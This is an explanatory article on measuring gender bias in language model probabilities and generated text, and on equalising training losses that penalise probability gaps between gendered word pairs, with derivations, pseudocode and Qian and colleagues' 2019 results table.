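# Training losses that equalise the probabilities of gendered phrases in language models

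## What is gender bias in generated text, and how is it measured?

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots, translation systems and predictive keyboards use such models, which learn their probabilities, and the associations these reflect, from large collections of human writing. Gender bias in a language model is a systematic difference in those probabilities, or in the text the model generates from them, that depends on the gender of the person being discussed. Researchers have tried to reduce it by editing the training text, altering the trained model, or changing the training objective to penalise any difference in probability between two phrases that differ only in gender.

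A standard example is the unfinished sentence "The nurse said that". In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave it to OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. The model gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% as the next word, and "he" about 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%. Favouring "he" after "man" is correct English, because the word specifies gender. But the model also made "she" about seven times as likely as "he" after "nurse", which doesn't specify gender.

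In their survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) divide the harms of bias into representational harms, such as stereotyping and demeaning language, and allocational harms, where a system gives people different treatment or opportunities because of their group. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Societal Biases in Language Generation* that representational harms are hard to quantify. Allocational harms are easier to picture now that employers use language models to screen job candidates.

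Current models still show gender bias, though not always in the expected direction. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, write 9,600 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the workers' gender. The model made its characters female more often than US labour statistics would predict, except in heavily male occupations. Each stage of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, raised the odds of a female character. After the last stage, the odds were 3.14 times those of the base model, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 76% if the odds had started even. The base model's occupational stereotypes persisted despite this shift.

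### How a model gives a phrase a probability

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 and nearly all chat models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. Masked models such as BERT instead fill in a blank using the tokens on both sides.

At each step, an autoregressive model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. In the distribution after "The nurse said that", "she" has a probability of 22.4% and "he" has 3.1%, while all other tokens share the remaining 74.5%.

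The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. Suppose that after either pronoun the model gives "was" a probability of 0.2 and then "tired" a probability of 0.01 (these two figures are invented). Then "she was tired" has probability 0.224 × 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.00045, and "he was tired" has probability 0.031 × 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.00006. These products shrink quickly as phrases get longer, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probabilities are about −7.71 for the "she" version and −9.69 for the "he" version. The log-probability gap between the two phrases is the difference, 1.98, which corresponds to the sevenfold ratio in the nurse example. A gap of zero means the phrases are equally likely.

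The two probabilities after the pronoun cancelled out here because they were the same in both versions, but they can differ. If the model assigned "tired" twice as high a probability after "she was" as after "he was", the gap would grow by 0.69, to 2.67. A gap between whole phrases therefore combines the model's prediction of the pronoun with its predictions of what people of each gender do and feel.

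Training determines all these numbers. The usual objective is cross-entropy, which at each position in the training text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. GPT-2's loss at the pronoun is 1.50 if the text reads "The nurse said that she" and 3.47 if it has "he" instead. Gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss. This average is lowest when the model's predictions match the proportions in the training text, so a model that learns perfectly from a corpus where nurses are mostly "she" will predict "she" for nurses.

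Perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy on text that the model did not see in training. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and researchers usually use perplexity to check that a change to a model has not made it worse at modelling language. Perplexity depends heavily on the text, so comparisons mean little unless they use the same test text. In *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, Bordia and Bowman (2019) trained one type of small recurrent network on three corpora and got perplexities of 62.56, 67.67 and 118.01.

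### Gender given occupation, occupation given gender

The nurse example concerns the probability of a gendered word given an occupation. One can also measure the probability of an occupation given a gendered word, by checking whether "doctor" is as likely after "She is a" as after "He is a". Gallegos and colleagues list these as separate conditions that a fair model might satisfy. Under "equal neutral associations", words such as "he" and "she" are equally likely in a neutral context. Under "equal social group associations", a neutral word is equally likely whichever group the context mentions.

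Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, use templates to measure bias in gender given occupation and in occupation given gender. For the first, they feed the model a fragment like "The doctor is a" and compare the probabilities of two paired gendered words, such as "man" and "woman". For the second, they feed it "He is a" and "She is a" and compare the probabilities of "doctor". In each case they take the absolute difference in log-probability and average it over occupations and word pairs. Without the absolute value, a bias towards women for nurses would cancel out an equal bias towards men for engineers.

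The score for occupation given gender and the score for gender given occupation can differ. In a corpus with 1,000 sentences about men and 500 about women, where 2% of each group are about doctors, "doctor" is equally likely given either gender. But a sentence about a doctor is twice as likely to be about a man (20 sentences against 10), because the corpus has twice as many sentences about men. Qian and colleagues note that this general imbalance affects the score for gender given occupation more. When a method is said to have "removed occupation bias", readers therefore need to know which score was used.

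### One token or a whole passage

In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) use the term "local bias" for bias in a single next-token prediction. To measure it, they take a context about a man, swap the gendered words to make it about a woman, and compare the two next-token distributions across the whole vocabulary, using a distance measure such as the KL divergence. The two contexts form a counterfactual pair, which means they differ only in their gendered words.

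Global bias is a difference between whole generated sentences or passages. For example, a model might continue "He was known for" with "being strong and assertive" and "She was known for" with "being quiet and shy". One way to detect it is to let the model finish both sentences, score each with a classifier and take the difference. Small local differences can add up to a large global one. If each of ten tokens in a passage is 10% more probable after "she" than after "he", the passage is 2.6 times as probable after "she".

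Liang and colleagues point out that any attempt to reduce bias must also preserve the knowledge a useful model needs. In "The man performing surgery on a patient is a", a high probability for "doctor" comes from both the association of "man" with "doctor", which is bias, and the association of "surgery" with "doctor", which is ordinary knowledge. They therefore check both whether the distributions match across the gender swap and whether the word that came next in the original text keeps a high probability in both versions.

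### Scores computed from probabilities

Gallegos and colleagues sort bias measures by what they use from the model: its embeddings (the internal vectors that represent words and sentences), its probabilities, or the text it generates. Most experiments with training losses report measures based on probabilities and on generated text. Most of the probability measures use one of two test sets.

StereoSet, which Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) introduced in *StereoSet*, contains 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion, about 2,000 of them on gender. Crowdworkers wrote three options for each context. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). In half the items the options are whole follow-up sentences. Three scores come out of this:

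- The stereotype score is the percentage of items in which the model finds the stereotype more likely than the anti-stereotype, averaged over target terms such as "girl". The ideal is 50: "soft" wins about as often as "determined".
- The language-modelling score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model finds a meaningful option more likely than the unrelated one. The ideal is 100: "fish" never wins.
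- The idealised context association test score, or ICAT, combines them: ICAT = language-modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50.

The formula gives 100 to a fluent model with no preference, 0 to one that always picks the stereotype (or always the anti-stereotype), and 50 to one that picks at random. *Galactica* (2022), the report on a 120-billion-parameter science model from Meta, lists gender results for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, with a language-modelling score of 75.6 and a stereotype score of 66.5. The ICAT is 75.6 × 33.5 / 50, or about 50.6, which is barely above the score for random picking even though the model could clearly write English. Galactica itself had a slightly lower language-modelling score, 74.6, but its stereotype score was 59.1, giving it a higher ICAT of 61.0. The ICAT is still in use, and *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language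 Models* (2026) reports an inverted version on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) is smaller, with 1,508 sentence pairs, 262 of them on gender. For each pair, crowdworkers wrote a sentence about a disadvantaged group, then changed only the words that name the group. One pair starts with "It was a very important discovery, one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the second sentence replaces "female" with "male". The stereotype score is again the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the more stereotyped sentence as more likely, and the ideal is 50. On the gender pairs, three masked models scored 58.0 (BERT), 57.3 (RoBERTa) and 64.9 (ALBERT).

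Papers differ in how they compute which sentence is likelier. Nangia and colleagues score only the words that the two sentences share, given the words that differ. They hide each shared word in turn and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words. They don't score the changed words because one may be more probable just because it is more common, as "John" is more common than "Shaniqua". Later work often scores the changed words instead. *MABEL* (2022), for example, compares the probabilities of the words unique to each sentence, on the ground that the original method is error-prone. For autoregressive models, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes scoring with plain log-probabilities. If these are summed over the whole sentence, the frequency of the changed word affects the score again. CrowS-Pairs scores from different papers may therefore not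 measure the same thing.

Both test sets also ignore the size of each preference. A model that slightly favours the stereotype in every pair scores 100, while one with strong preferences, some for the stereotype and some against it, can score 50. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) repeats a broader criticism that probability scores often fail to track discriminatory decisions.

### Scores computed from generated text

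The oldest of these measures counts how often words appear near gendered words. Bordia and Bowman generate a large body of text and look at the ten words on either side of each word. A word's co-occurrence bias is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency near female words to its frequency near male words. If "nurse" makes up 4 in every 1,000 words near female terms and 1 in every 1,000 near male terms, its score is log 4, or about 1.39. A score of zero means the word is equally frequent near both, and a model's score is the average absolute score over all words. Qian and colleagues use a close variant and also report the ratio of male to female words in the text.

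Sentiment difference measures how much more positive text about one group is than text about another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, had the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 write 1,000 continuations about a friend who is a baker and 1,000 about a friend who is an accountant, then scored each from 0 to 1 with a commercial sentiment tool. The texts about bakers scored higher, and the distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13. This distance is the gap between the shares of texts scoring above a given cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs. The same procedure works with a male and a female name in place of the two occupations.

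In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring regard, or how positively a text portrays the person it is about, instead of sentiment. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard for XYZ, while "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard. They trained a classifier to score regard and applied it to GPT-2's continuations of prompts such as "The woman worked as". The continuations portrayed women less favourably than men when the prompt was about jobs, but men less favourably than women when it was about reputation ("The man was known for"), a difference that a single regard score for the model can hide.

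The simplest measure is to sample many texts from one prompt and count how many are about each gender. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) uses openings from Wikipedia, such as "A flight nurse is a registered", and labels a text male if it contains more words from a short male list ("he", "his", "man" and so on) than from the matching female list. If 70 of 100 continuations are labelled female, 10 male and 20 neither, the model leans female for flight nurses. Word lists miss some cases. Gadhia and colleagues found that 15.9% of the narratives they generated with a stated gender were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns, so they used a second language model to infer the gender. Its inferences matched the stated gender 90.5% of the time.

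A language model computes the probability of every possible next token in one pass, so measuring bias in that token doesn't require sampling. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. Unmodified sampling would only estimate the same numbers more slowly. In a longer story, the character's gender may not appear for several sentences, and there are far too many possible texts to add up their probabilities, so sampling is the practical method. However, Gallegos and colleagues warn that the length of the text and the temperature (a setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens) can change the measured bias enough to reverse a conclusion.

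## How does a gap between two phrase probabilities become a training loss?

A training program can compute the log-probability gap from the model's outputs at every step. It can therefore add a penalty on the gap to the cross-entropy loss and let gradient descent lower both at once. The added term is a regulariser, meaning that it pushes the model towards a property that the main loss ignores:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × regulariser

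The researcher chooses λ, the regularisation weight. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and larger values make the gap smaller but reduce accuracy on the training text more. An equalising loss is a regulariser that penalises the probability gap between the members of a gendered word pair, such as "he" and "she", or of a counterfactual pair.

### The absolute gap between two words

Qian and colleagues proposed the word-level version in 2019. At position t in the training text, their regulariser is

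R(t) = (1/G) × Σ |log( p(fᵢ) / p(mᵢ) )|

where fᵢ and mᵢ are the female and male words of the i-th pair, G is the number of pairs, and p is the model's next-token probability at that position. They used an existing list of 223 pairs and averaged R(t) over all positions. Each ratio compares "actress" only with "actor" and "congresswoman" only with "congressman", so the term leaves the choice between acting and politics to the training text.

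The formula gets simpler once the probabilities are written out. The softmax gives a word with logit z the probability e^z / Z, where Z is the total over the whole vocabulary. Both words of a pair share the same Z, so it cancels:

log( p(f) / p(m) ) = (z_f − log Z) − (z_m − log Z) = z_f − z_m = d

The gap is the difference between two raw scores, and no other word in the vocabulary affects it. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su, 2024) uses this form directly in its regulariser for BERT, which sums over pairs the absolute difference between the two scores before the softmax. The regulariser is applied where the model has to fill in a gender-neutral noun.

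The gradient is the change in the loss per unit change in each logit. For |d|, it is +1 for the likelier word and −1 for the other. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first logit and raises the second. The gradient is the same size whether one word is 20 times or 1.01 times as likely as the other, and the adjustment stops only when the two probabilities are exactly equal. The absolute value has a kink at that point, so if a step overshoots it, the next gradient has the same size but the opposite sign.

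Because the regulariser averages over 223 pairs, its gradient on each logit is small, 1/223 or about 0.0045 when λ = 1. The cross-entropy gradient is much larger on the word that actually came next, up to 1 in magnitude. On any other word, it equals that word's probability, which is close to zero for most gendered words at most positions. The regulariser acts on all 223 pairs at every position, even where the next word is "of".

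### KL divergence from 50/50

Wang and Demberg (2024), in *A Parameter-Efficient Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Stereotypical Bias in Language Models*, replaced the absolute gap with a KL divergence. They first rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1, which gives the female word the share

q = p(f) / (p(f) + p(m))

and the male word the share 1 − q. The loss is the KL divergence of these shares from an even split, averaged over pairs:

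KL = ½ log(½ / q) + ½ log(½ / (1 − q))

It is zero at q = ½ and grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. Because q equals 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), this loss also depends only on d. Multiplying the two shares gives

q(1 − q) = 1 / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2))²

and putting that into the KL formula leaves

KL = log( (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2)) / 2 ) = log cosh(d/2)

where cosh, the hyperbolic cosine, is the average of e^x and e^(−x). The gradient is q − ½ on the female word's logit and ½ − q on the male word's.

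Statisticians already use log cosh as a compromise between squared and absolute error. According to *Statistical Properties of the log-cosh Loss Function Used in Machine Learning* (2022), log cosh(x) is close to x²/2 near zero and to |x| − log 2 far from it, with a smooth transition between them. For a gap d, log cosh(d/2) is therefore about d²/8 when |d| is small and |d|/2 − 0.69 when |d| is large.

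| Likelier word favoured by | Gap d | Absolute loss: size of gradient | KL loss | KL loss: size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.024 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.059 | 0.167 |
| 6 to 1 | 1.79 | 1 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| 20 to 1 | 3.00 | 1 | 0.854 | 0.452 |
| 100 to 1 | 4.61 | 1 | 1.619 | 0.490 |

Wang and Demberg gave two reasons for the change: the new loss can handle more than two groups, by using an even split over all of them, and it accepts targets other than 50/50. They did not give smoothness as a reason.

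Wang and Demberg also changed where the loss applies. Qian and colleagues penalise the gap at every position, including after "The little girl is actually a famous", where "actress" should be more likely than "actor". Equalising the two there teaches the model bad English. Qian and colleagues noted this problem and left a context-aware version to future work. Wang and Demberg apply the loss only when the earlier part of the sentence contains no gendered word and at least one word from a list of 209 gender-neutral but stereotyped words, such as "programmer". A word list is a crude filter, since a first name can also reveal gender, but it excludes the clearest cases.

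### One gradient step by hand

Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.30 and "he" 0.05 after "The nurse said that". The gap between their log probabilities is log(0.30/0.05) = log 6, or 1.79. The share of "she" within the pair is 0.30/0.35 = 0.857, so the KL loss is ½ log(0.5/0.857) + ½ log(0.5/0.143) = 0.357. The gradient on the logit of "she" is 0.857 − 0.5 = 0.357, which matches the loss to three decimal places by coincidence.

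If we treat the two logits as the parameters and leave out cross-entropy, one step of size 1 lowers the logit of "she" by 0.357 and raises that of "he" by 0.357, so the gap shrinks by 0.714 to 1.08. Before normalisation, the probabilities become 0.30 × e^(−0.357) = 0.210 and 0.05 × e^(0.357) = 0.071. With the unchanged 0.65 for everything else, they add up to 0.931, and dividing by this total gives 0.225 for "she" and 0.077 for "he". "She" is now 2.9 times as likely as "he", down from 6 times, and the loss has fallen to 0.139. The next three steps bring the gap to 0.59, 0.30 and 0.15, shrinking it by less each time.

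With the absolute loss and the same step size, each logit moves by 1 at every step, so the gap alternates between 1.79 and −0.21 indefinitely. A smaller step size makes the oscillation smaller but doesn't remove it. At 0.01, the gap ends up moving back and forth within a band 0.02 wide.

The step also moved some probability to other words, whose share rose from 0.65 to 0.70. If the gap closed completely in this way, "she" and "he" would each end up at 0.137, and their total would fall from 0.35 to 0.27. The equalising loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so it doesn't penalise this drop, and the cross-entropy loss has to prevent it.

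In a real network, the program passes the gradient on the logits back through the layers and updates the weights. The same weights serve many contexts, so an update computed after "nurse" can also change the predictions after "doctor" or "my sister". The loss can therefore reduce bias in sentences outside its training data, but it can also damage predictions that were right.

### How λ sets the balance

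Suppose the training text continues a certain context with "she" 30% of the time and "he" 5% of the time, and that the network can set the probabilities for this context freely. Cross-entropy alone would lead to a ratio of 6 to 1. With the KL loss on this one pair, the total loss is lowest when the ratio of "she" to "he" is

(0.30 + λ/2) / (0.05 + λ/2)

This is the ratio the model would learn from a corpus with an extra λ/2 of each pronoun. At λ = 0.1 it is 3.5, at λ = 1 it is 1.45, and at λ = 10 it is 1.05. The gap never closes completely, because the KL loss has almost no gradient near equality while cross-entropy still pushes the model towards the corpus proportions.

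The gradient of the absolute loss does not shrink as the gap narrows, so the loss can close the gap at a finite λ. In this example, the ratio is 1.33 at λ = 0.1. It reaches exactly 1 at λ = 0.125, half the difference between 0.30 and 0.05, and stays there for larger λ. When the loss averages over G pairs, the weight on each pair is λ/G, so the λ needed to close each gap rises by a factor of G. The same λ can therefore have very different effects in two papers, depending on the form of the loss, the number of pairs and the positions the loss covers.

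### From a word to a phrase

An equalising loss for phrases replaces d with D, the gap between the log-probabilities of two whole sentences. Wang and Demberg swap the gendered words in a sentence, compute the probability of each version, rescale the two probabilities to sum to 1, and take the KL divergence from 50/50. The result is log cosh(D/2). They use this term alongside the word-level one because some stereotypes span several words, and no single next-token prediction contains them.

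In the pair "The nurse said that she had fixed the engine" and "The nurse said that he had fixed the engine", the shared opening cancels, so the sentence gap is

D = (gap between "she" and "he") + (gap in "had fixed the engine" after each pronoun)

Nangia and colleagues use a similar split in their CrowS-Pairs score. They limited the score to masked models because the changed words can appear anywhere in a sentence, and they knew of no tractable way to condition on later words in an autoregressive model. The split used here avoids that problem by running from left to right, but its second part covers only the text after the first gendered word.

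The two parts can have opposite signs and cancel out. Suppose the model gives "she" a probability of 0.30 and "he" 0.05 as before, and then gives "had fixed the engine" a probability of 0.001 after "she" and 0.006 after "he". The first gap is +1.79 and the second is −1.79. Both sentences have a probability of 0.0003 from the pronoun onwards, so D, the loss and the gradient are all zero. Training on this pair changes nothing, even though "she" is still six times as likely as "he" for the nurse, and "had fixed the engine" is still six times as likely after "he" as after "she".

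Partial cancellation can be worse. If the second gap were −1.00, D would be 0.79, and the gradient would push both gaps down equally. If they then moved by the same amount, they would settle at +1.40 and −1.40. The loss would be zero, but the model would associate men with engines more strongly than it did before training.

Cancellation would be impossible if the loss covered every possible continuation. The probabilities of all continuations after a pronoun add up to 1, so the probabilities of all sentences with that pronoun add up to the probability of the pronoun. If each sentence about "she" were exactly as likely as its counterpart about "he", the two pronouns would therefore be equally likely, and so would their matching continuations. A training set contains only a few continuations of each context, so cancellation can still happen in practice.

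The remedy is to penalise the parts separately. Wang and Demberg's full objective is a weighted sum of four terms: cross-entropy on both versions of each sentence, the word-level equalising loss, the sentence-level equalising loss, and a term that compares predictions of neutral words after the two versions. When the word-level term has closed the pronoun gap, the sentence-level term can reach zero only if the gap in the following text is also zero. But that second gap is a sum over tokens, so a male-leaning word can still offset a female-leaning one.

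In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) build sentences for each profession from templates and 11 gendered word pairs. For autoregressive models, they add up e^(−loss) over all the female sentences and, separately, over all the male ones, where "loss" is the model's loss on the sentence. They then compute the two shares and the KL divergence from the target. This coarser measure allows a further kind of cancellation, since a profession can score zero if one female word is too likely and another is too unlikely.

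They add a separate language-modelling term for masked models but not for autoregressive ones, because they argue that the sentence loss already reflects how well the model predicts text. This doesn't justify leaving the term out, since the shares depend only on the ratio of the two sums. If the loss on every sentence rose by the same amount, the model would get worse at predicting text but the KL divergence would stay the same.

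### Phrases with different numbers of tokens

Qian and colleagues used a word-level model, in which "himself" and "herself" are one token each. In current models, the two members of a pair may have different numbers of tokens. For example, the tokeniser that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues used for their GPT-2-type models in *Under the Influence* (2026) splits "himself" into two tokens but keeps each of the other reflexive pronouns as one. They point out that the summed log-probability favours the member with fewer tokens, since each additional token can only lower the sum. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimates the effect at 2.88 in log-probability, so a string can be about 17 times less likely solely because the tokeniser splits it.

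The usual correction is to divide each log-probability by the number of tokens, but this tends to overcorrect because the second piece of a word is often nearly certain once the model has produced the first. Suppose one word is a single token with probability 0.02, and its partner is two tokens with probabilities 0.02 and 0.9. Their log-probabilities are almost equal, at −3.91 and −4.02. Dividing the second by two gives −2.01, which makes the longer word appear far more likely. An equalising loss on these averages would reach zero only when the two-token word had a probability of 0.0004, one-fiftieth of its partner's.

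The same thing happens with real words. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared two-token singular verbs with one-token plural verbs and found that, after the early stages of training, the two-token verbs always had a higher average log-probability. Sindlinger and colleagues also conclude that normalising by length shifts the bias without removing it.

The sum of the token log-probabilities is the better choice for a training loss because it is the log-probability that the model will write the phrase. However, the loss then penalises differences caused by the tokeniser as if they were gender bias. Wang and Demberg avoid this problem in their word-level loss by using only pairs in which both words are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. If two phrases have the same number of tokens, dividing by that number only rescales the gap.

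Even "he" can correspond to several tokens, because most tokenisers have separate entries for "he", "He" and the same words with a space in front. *Guilt by Association* (2026) adds up the probabilities of each gender's variants before taking the log ratio. A training loss can do the same. Z still cancels, and each variant receives a share of the gradient proportional to its probability.

### Reading probabilities and scoring samples

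The equalising loss is differentiable, except at the kink of the absolute value. A small change in any weight changes the logits, the gap and the loss by small amounts that the program can calculate exactly. A score on generated text isn't differentiable in this way, because the program draws each word at random from the distribution, and a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the drawn word the same. Ordinary backpropagation therefore can't compute a gradient from, for example, a count of how many of 100 sampled texts contain "she".

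The count is also noisy. If "he" has a probability of 0.05, anything from 3 to 7 cases in 100 samples would be unremarkable.

Bias of this kind is also distributional, meaning it lies in the proportions among many texts. The sentence "The nurse said that she was tired" is fine on its own, so a reward that scores each text separately has nothing to correct. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) calls a requirement on each text "pointwise" (every text is about sports) and a requirement on the whole collection "distributional" (half the texts mention a female character).

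Khalifa and colleagues meet the second kind by reweighting the original model. If it mentions a female character in 20% of its texts, multiplying the weight of those texts by 4 and rescaling gives 50%. Of all the distributions that reach 50%, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original. The reweighted distribution can score a finished text but can't generate one word by word, so they train a second model to imitate it. They sample texts and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its weight. This is a form of policy gradient, a family of reinforcement-learning methods that learn from scored samples.

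In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning on a model's answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in the gender or race they mention. They want the two sets of answers to match in advice, assumptions and tone. No general formula extracts these from free text, so they use a reward model, a network that scores the quality of an answer, as a proxy. Their loss is half the squared difference between the average rewards of the two sets. If the averages are 2.0 and 1.5, training lowers the reward of above-average answers in the first set and raises it in the second, in proportion to the 0.5 difference.

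Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so their scores have no common scale across prompts, and a difference in average scores may come from the reward model itself. Demir and colleagues address this by swapping the gendered words in one set of answers and scoring both sets under the same prompt.

An equalising loss needs neither samples nor a reward model, but it covers only the words on its list, in contexts taken from existing text. It therefore misses a character's gender when only a first name in the story indicates it, though a score on the whole story can catch it.

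### Cost and pseudocode

The word-level loss needs no extra forward passes, because the cross-entropy already requires the logits at every position and the regulariser only computes differences between a few hundred of them. Qian and colleagues note that training on gender-swapped copies of the text doubles the data.

A sentence-level loss requires two passes, one over each version of the sentence. In training, Shrestha and Srinivasan's score for a single profession combines 22 gendered words with 3 templates, which makes 66 short sentences. Sampling takes the most compute. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes, one after another, and policy-gradient methods need several answers per prompt before the reward model runs.

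One training step with both equalising losses looks like this, with separate weights for words and sentences:

```
logits_f = model(sentence_f)          # female version, one pass
logits_m = model(sentence_m)          # male version, one pass
ce = average cross-entropy over both versions

word_loss, n = 0, 0
for logits in (logits_f, logits_m):
    for t in positions with a stereotyped word
             but no gendered word before them:
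        for (f, m) in single_token_pairs:
            d = logits[t][f] - logits[t][m]
            word_loss += log(cosh(d / 2))   # 2019 form: abs(d)
            n += 1

D = logprob(sentence_f) - logprob(sentence_m)  # from the same logits
sentence_loss = log(cosh(D / 2))

loss = ce + lambda_word * word_loss / max(n, 1)
          + lambda_sentence * sentence_loss
compute gradients of loss; update the weights
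```

For long sentences, D can be so large that cosh overflows. The program can avoid this by computing log cosh(x) in the equivalent form |x| + log(1 + e^(−2|x|)) − log 2.

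## What did the first models trained with this loss show?

At a student workshop in 2019, Qian and colleagues presented the first language models trained with an equalising loss. Giving the loss a weight of 0.01 removed over 90% of the bias on a test computed directly from the models' probabilities. The text that the models generated hardly changed at that weight, and its bias fell by more than half only at weights of 0.8 to 2.

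### The precursor: a penalty on word vectors

Earlier in 2019, Bordia and Bowman had tried a different regulariser, which acts on a model's embeddings. For each pair such as "man" and "woman", they took half the difference between the two word vectors. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, and kept enough directions to cover half of the variation. These directions, B, stand for gender. The added loss is

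λ × ‖NB‖²

where N holds the vectors of the gender-neutral words and ‖NB‖² is the sum of their squared components along the gender directions. If the vector for "nurse" has a component of 0.3 along one such direction, it adds 0.09 to the sum.

Bordia and Bowman trained a three-layer LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that processes text word by word and carries a running memory. They used three corpora and generated a million words from each trained model. On a 1% sample of *Daily Mail* news articles, the co-occurrence bias of the generated text fell from 0.51 without the penalty to 0.34 at λ = 0.5, then rose to 0.62 at λ = 1. On the other two corpora, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, bias was lowest at λ = 0.01, and at λ = 1 it was again higher than without the penalty. They attributed the rise to unstable training.

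The result also depended on how they counted words near a gendered word. The scores above count all words within ten places equally. A second version has no cut-off and gives words less weight the further away they are. On that version, the *Daily Mail* score nearly doubled at λ = 0.1, from 0.43 to 0.85, whereas on the first version it had fallen by a quarter. The Penn Treebank score also rose at every λ, and only WikiText-2 improved. Bordia and Bowman write that the two versions follow the same pattern, but their own figures for two of the three corpora don't support this.

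The scores of individual words also changed unevenly as λ increased. In text from the WikiText-2 model, "manager" scored −1.60 without the penalty, −0.04 at λ = 0.01 and −1.08 at λ = 0.5. A negative score means that the word appears more often near male words.

The published results cover only a penalty on the input embeddings, because penalising the input and output embeddings together raised perplexity much more. The output embeddings and the other layers could therefore still learn gender associations. Bordia and Bowman acknowledged this, and thought it "highly likely" that their debiased models still contained significant bias that their measure could not detect.

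### Moving the penalty to the output

Qian and colleagues had another reason not to edit the embeddings directly. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg had found that stereotypically female words still cluster together after the gender component is removed from their embeddings, as do stereotypically male ones, so the bias is easy to recover. Qian and colleagues concluded that the geometric definition of bias was incomplete. They instead penalised the gap between the output probabilities of paired words and let gradient descent adjust whichever layers produced it.

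The model was an LSTM with two hidden layers of 300 units each, small even for 2019, and it started from GloVe, a published set of word vectors. The training text was a random 5% of the *Daily Mail* corpus, about 8.25 million tokens. To measure bias in generated text, the researchers had each trained model write 10,000 documents of 500 words. They also trained a model with Bordia and Bowman's embedding penalty, at the best weight they found, and one with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds a gender-swapped copy of the training text.

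| Training | Co-occurrence bias | Adjusted co-occurrence bias | Male words per female word | Perplexity | Gender given occupation | Occupation given gender | Embedding bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Training text itself) | 0.340 | 0.213 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Baseline | 0.531 | 0.282 | 1.415 | 117.8 | 1.447 | 97.8 | 0.528 |
| Embedding penalty | 0.381 | 0.329 | 1.028 | 114.4 | 1.861 | 108.7 | 0.373 |
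| CDA | 0.208 | 0.149 | 1.037 | 118.0 | 0.703 | 56.8 | 0.268 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.492 | 0.245 | 1.445 | 118.6 | 0.111 | 9.3 | 0.077 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.208 | 1.463 | 118.7 | 0.013 | 2.3 | 0.018 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.173 | 1.252 | 120.3 | 0.000 | 1.2 | 0.006 |
| λ = 0.8 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 1.096 | 119.8 | 0.001 | 1.4 | 0.002 |
| λ = 1 | 0.218 | 0.153 | 1.049 | 121.0 | 0.000 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| λ = 2 | 0.221 | 0.157 | 1.020 | 123.2 | 0.000 | 0.5 | 0.000 |
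| λ = 0.5 and CDA | 0.205 | 0.145 | 1.012 | 118.0 | 0.000 | 0.2 | 0.000 |

The first three columns of numbers describe the generated text. The unadjusted score compares how many times each neutral word appears near male and near female words, and the adjusted score first divides each count by the total number of words of that gender. The two occupation columns give the results of the template probes from the first section. Embedding bias measures whether an occupation's vector lies closer to the male or the female word of each pair.

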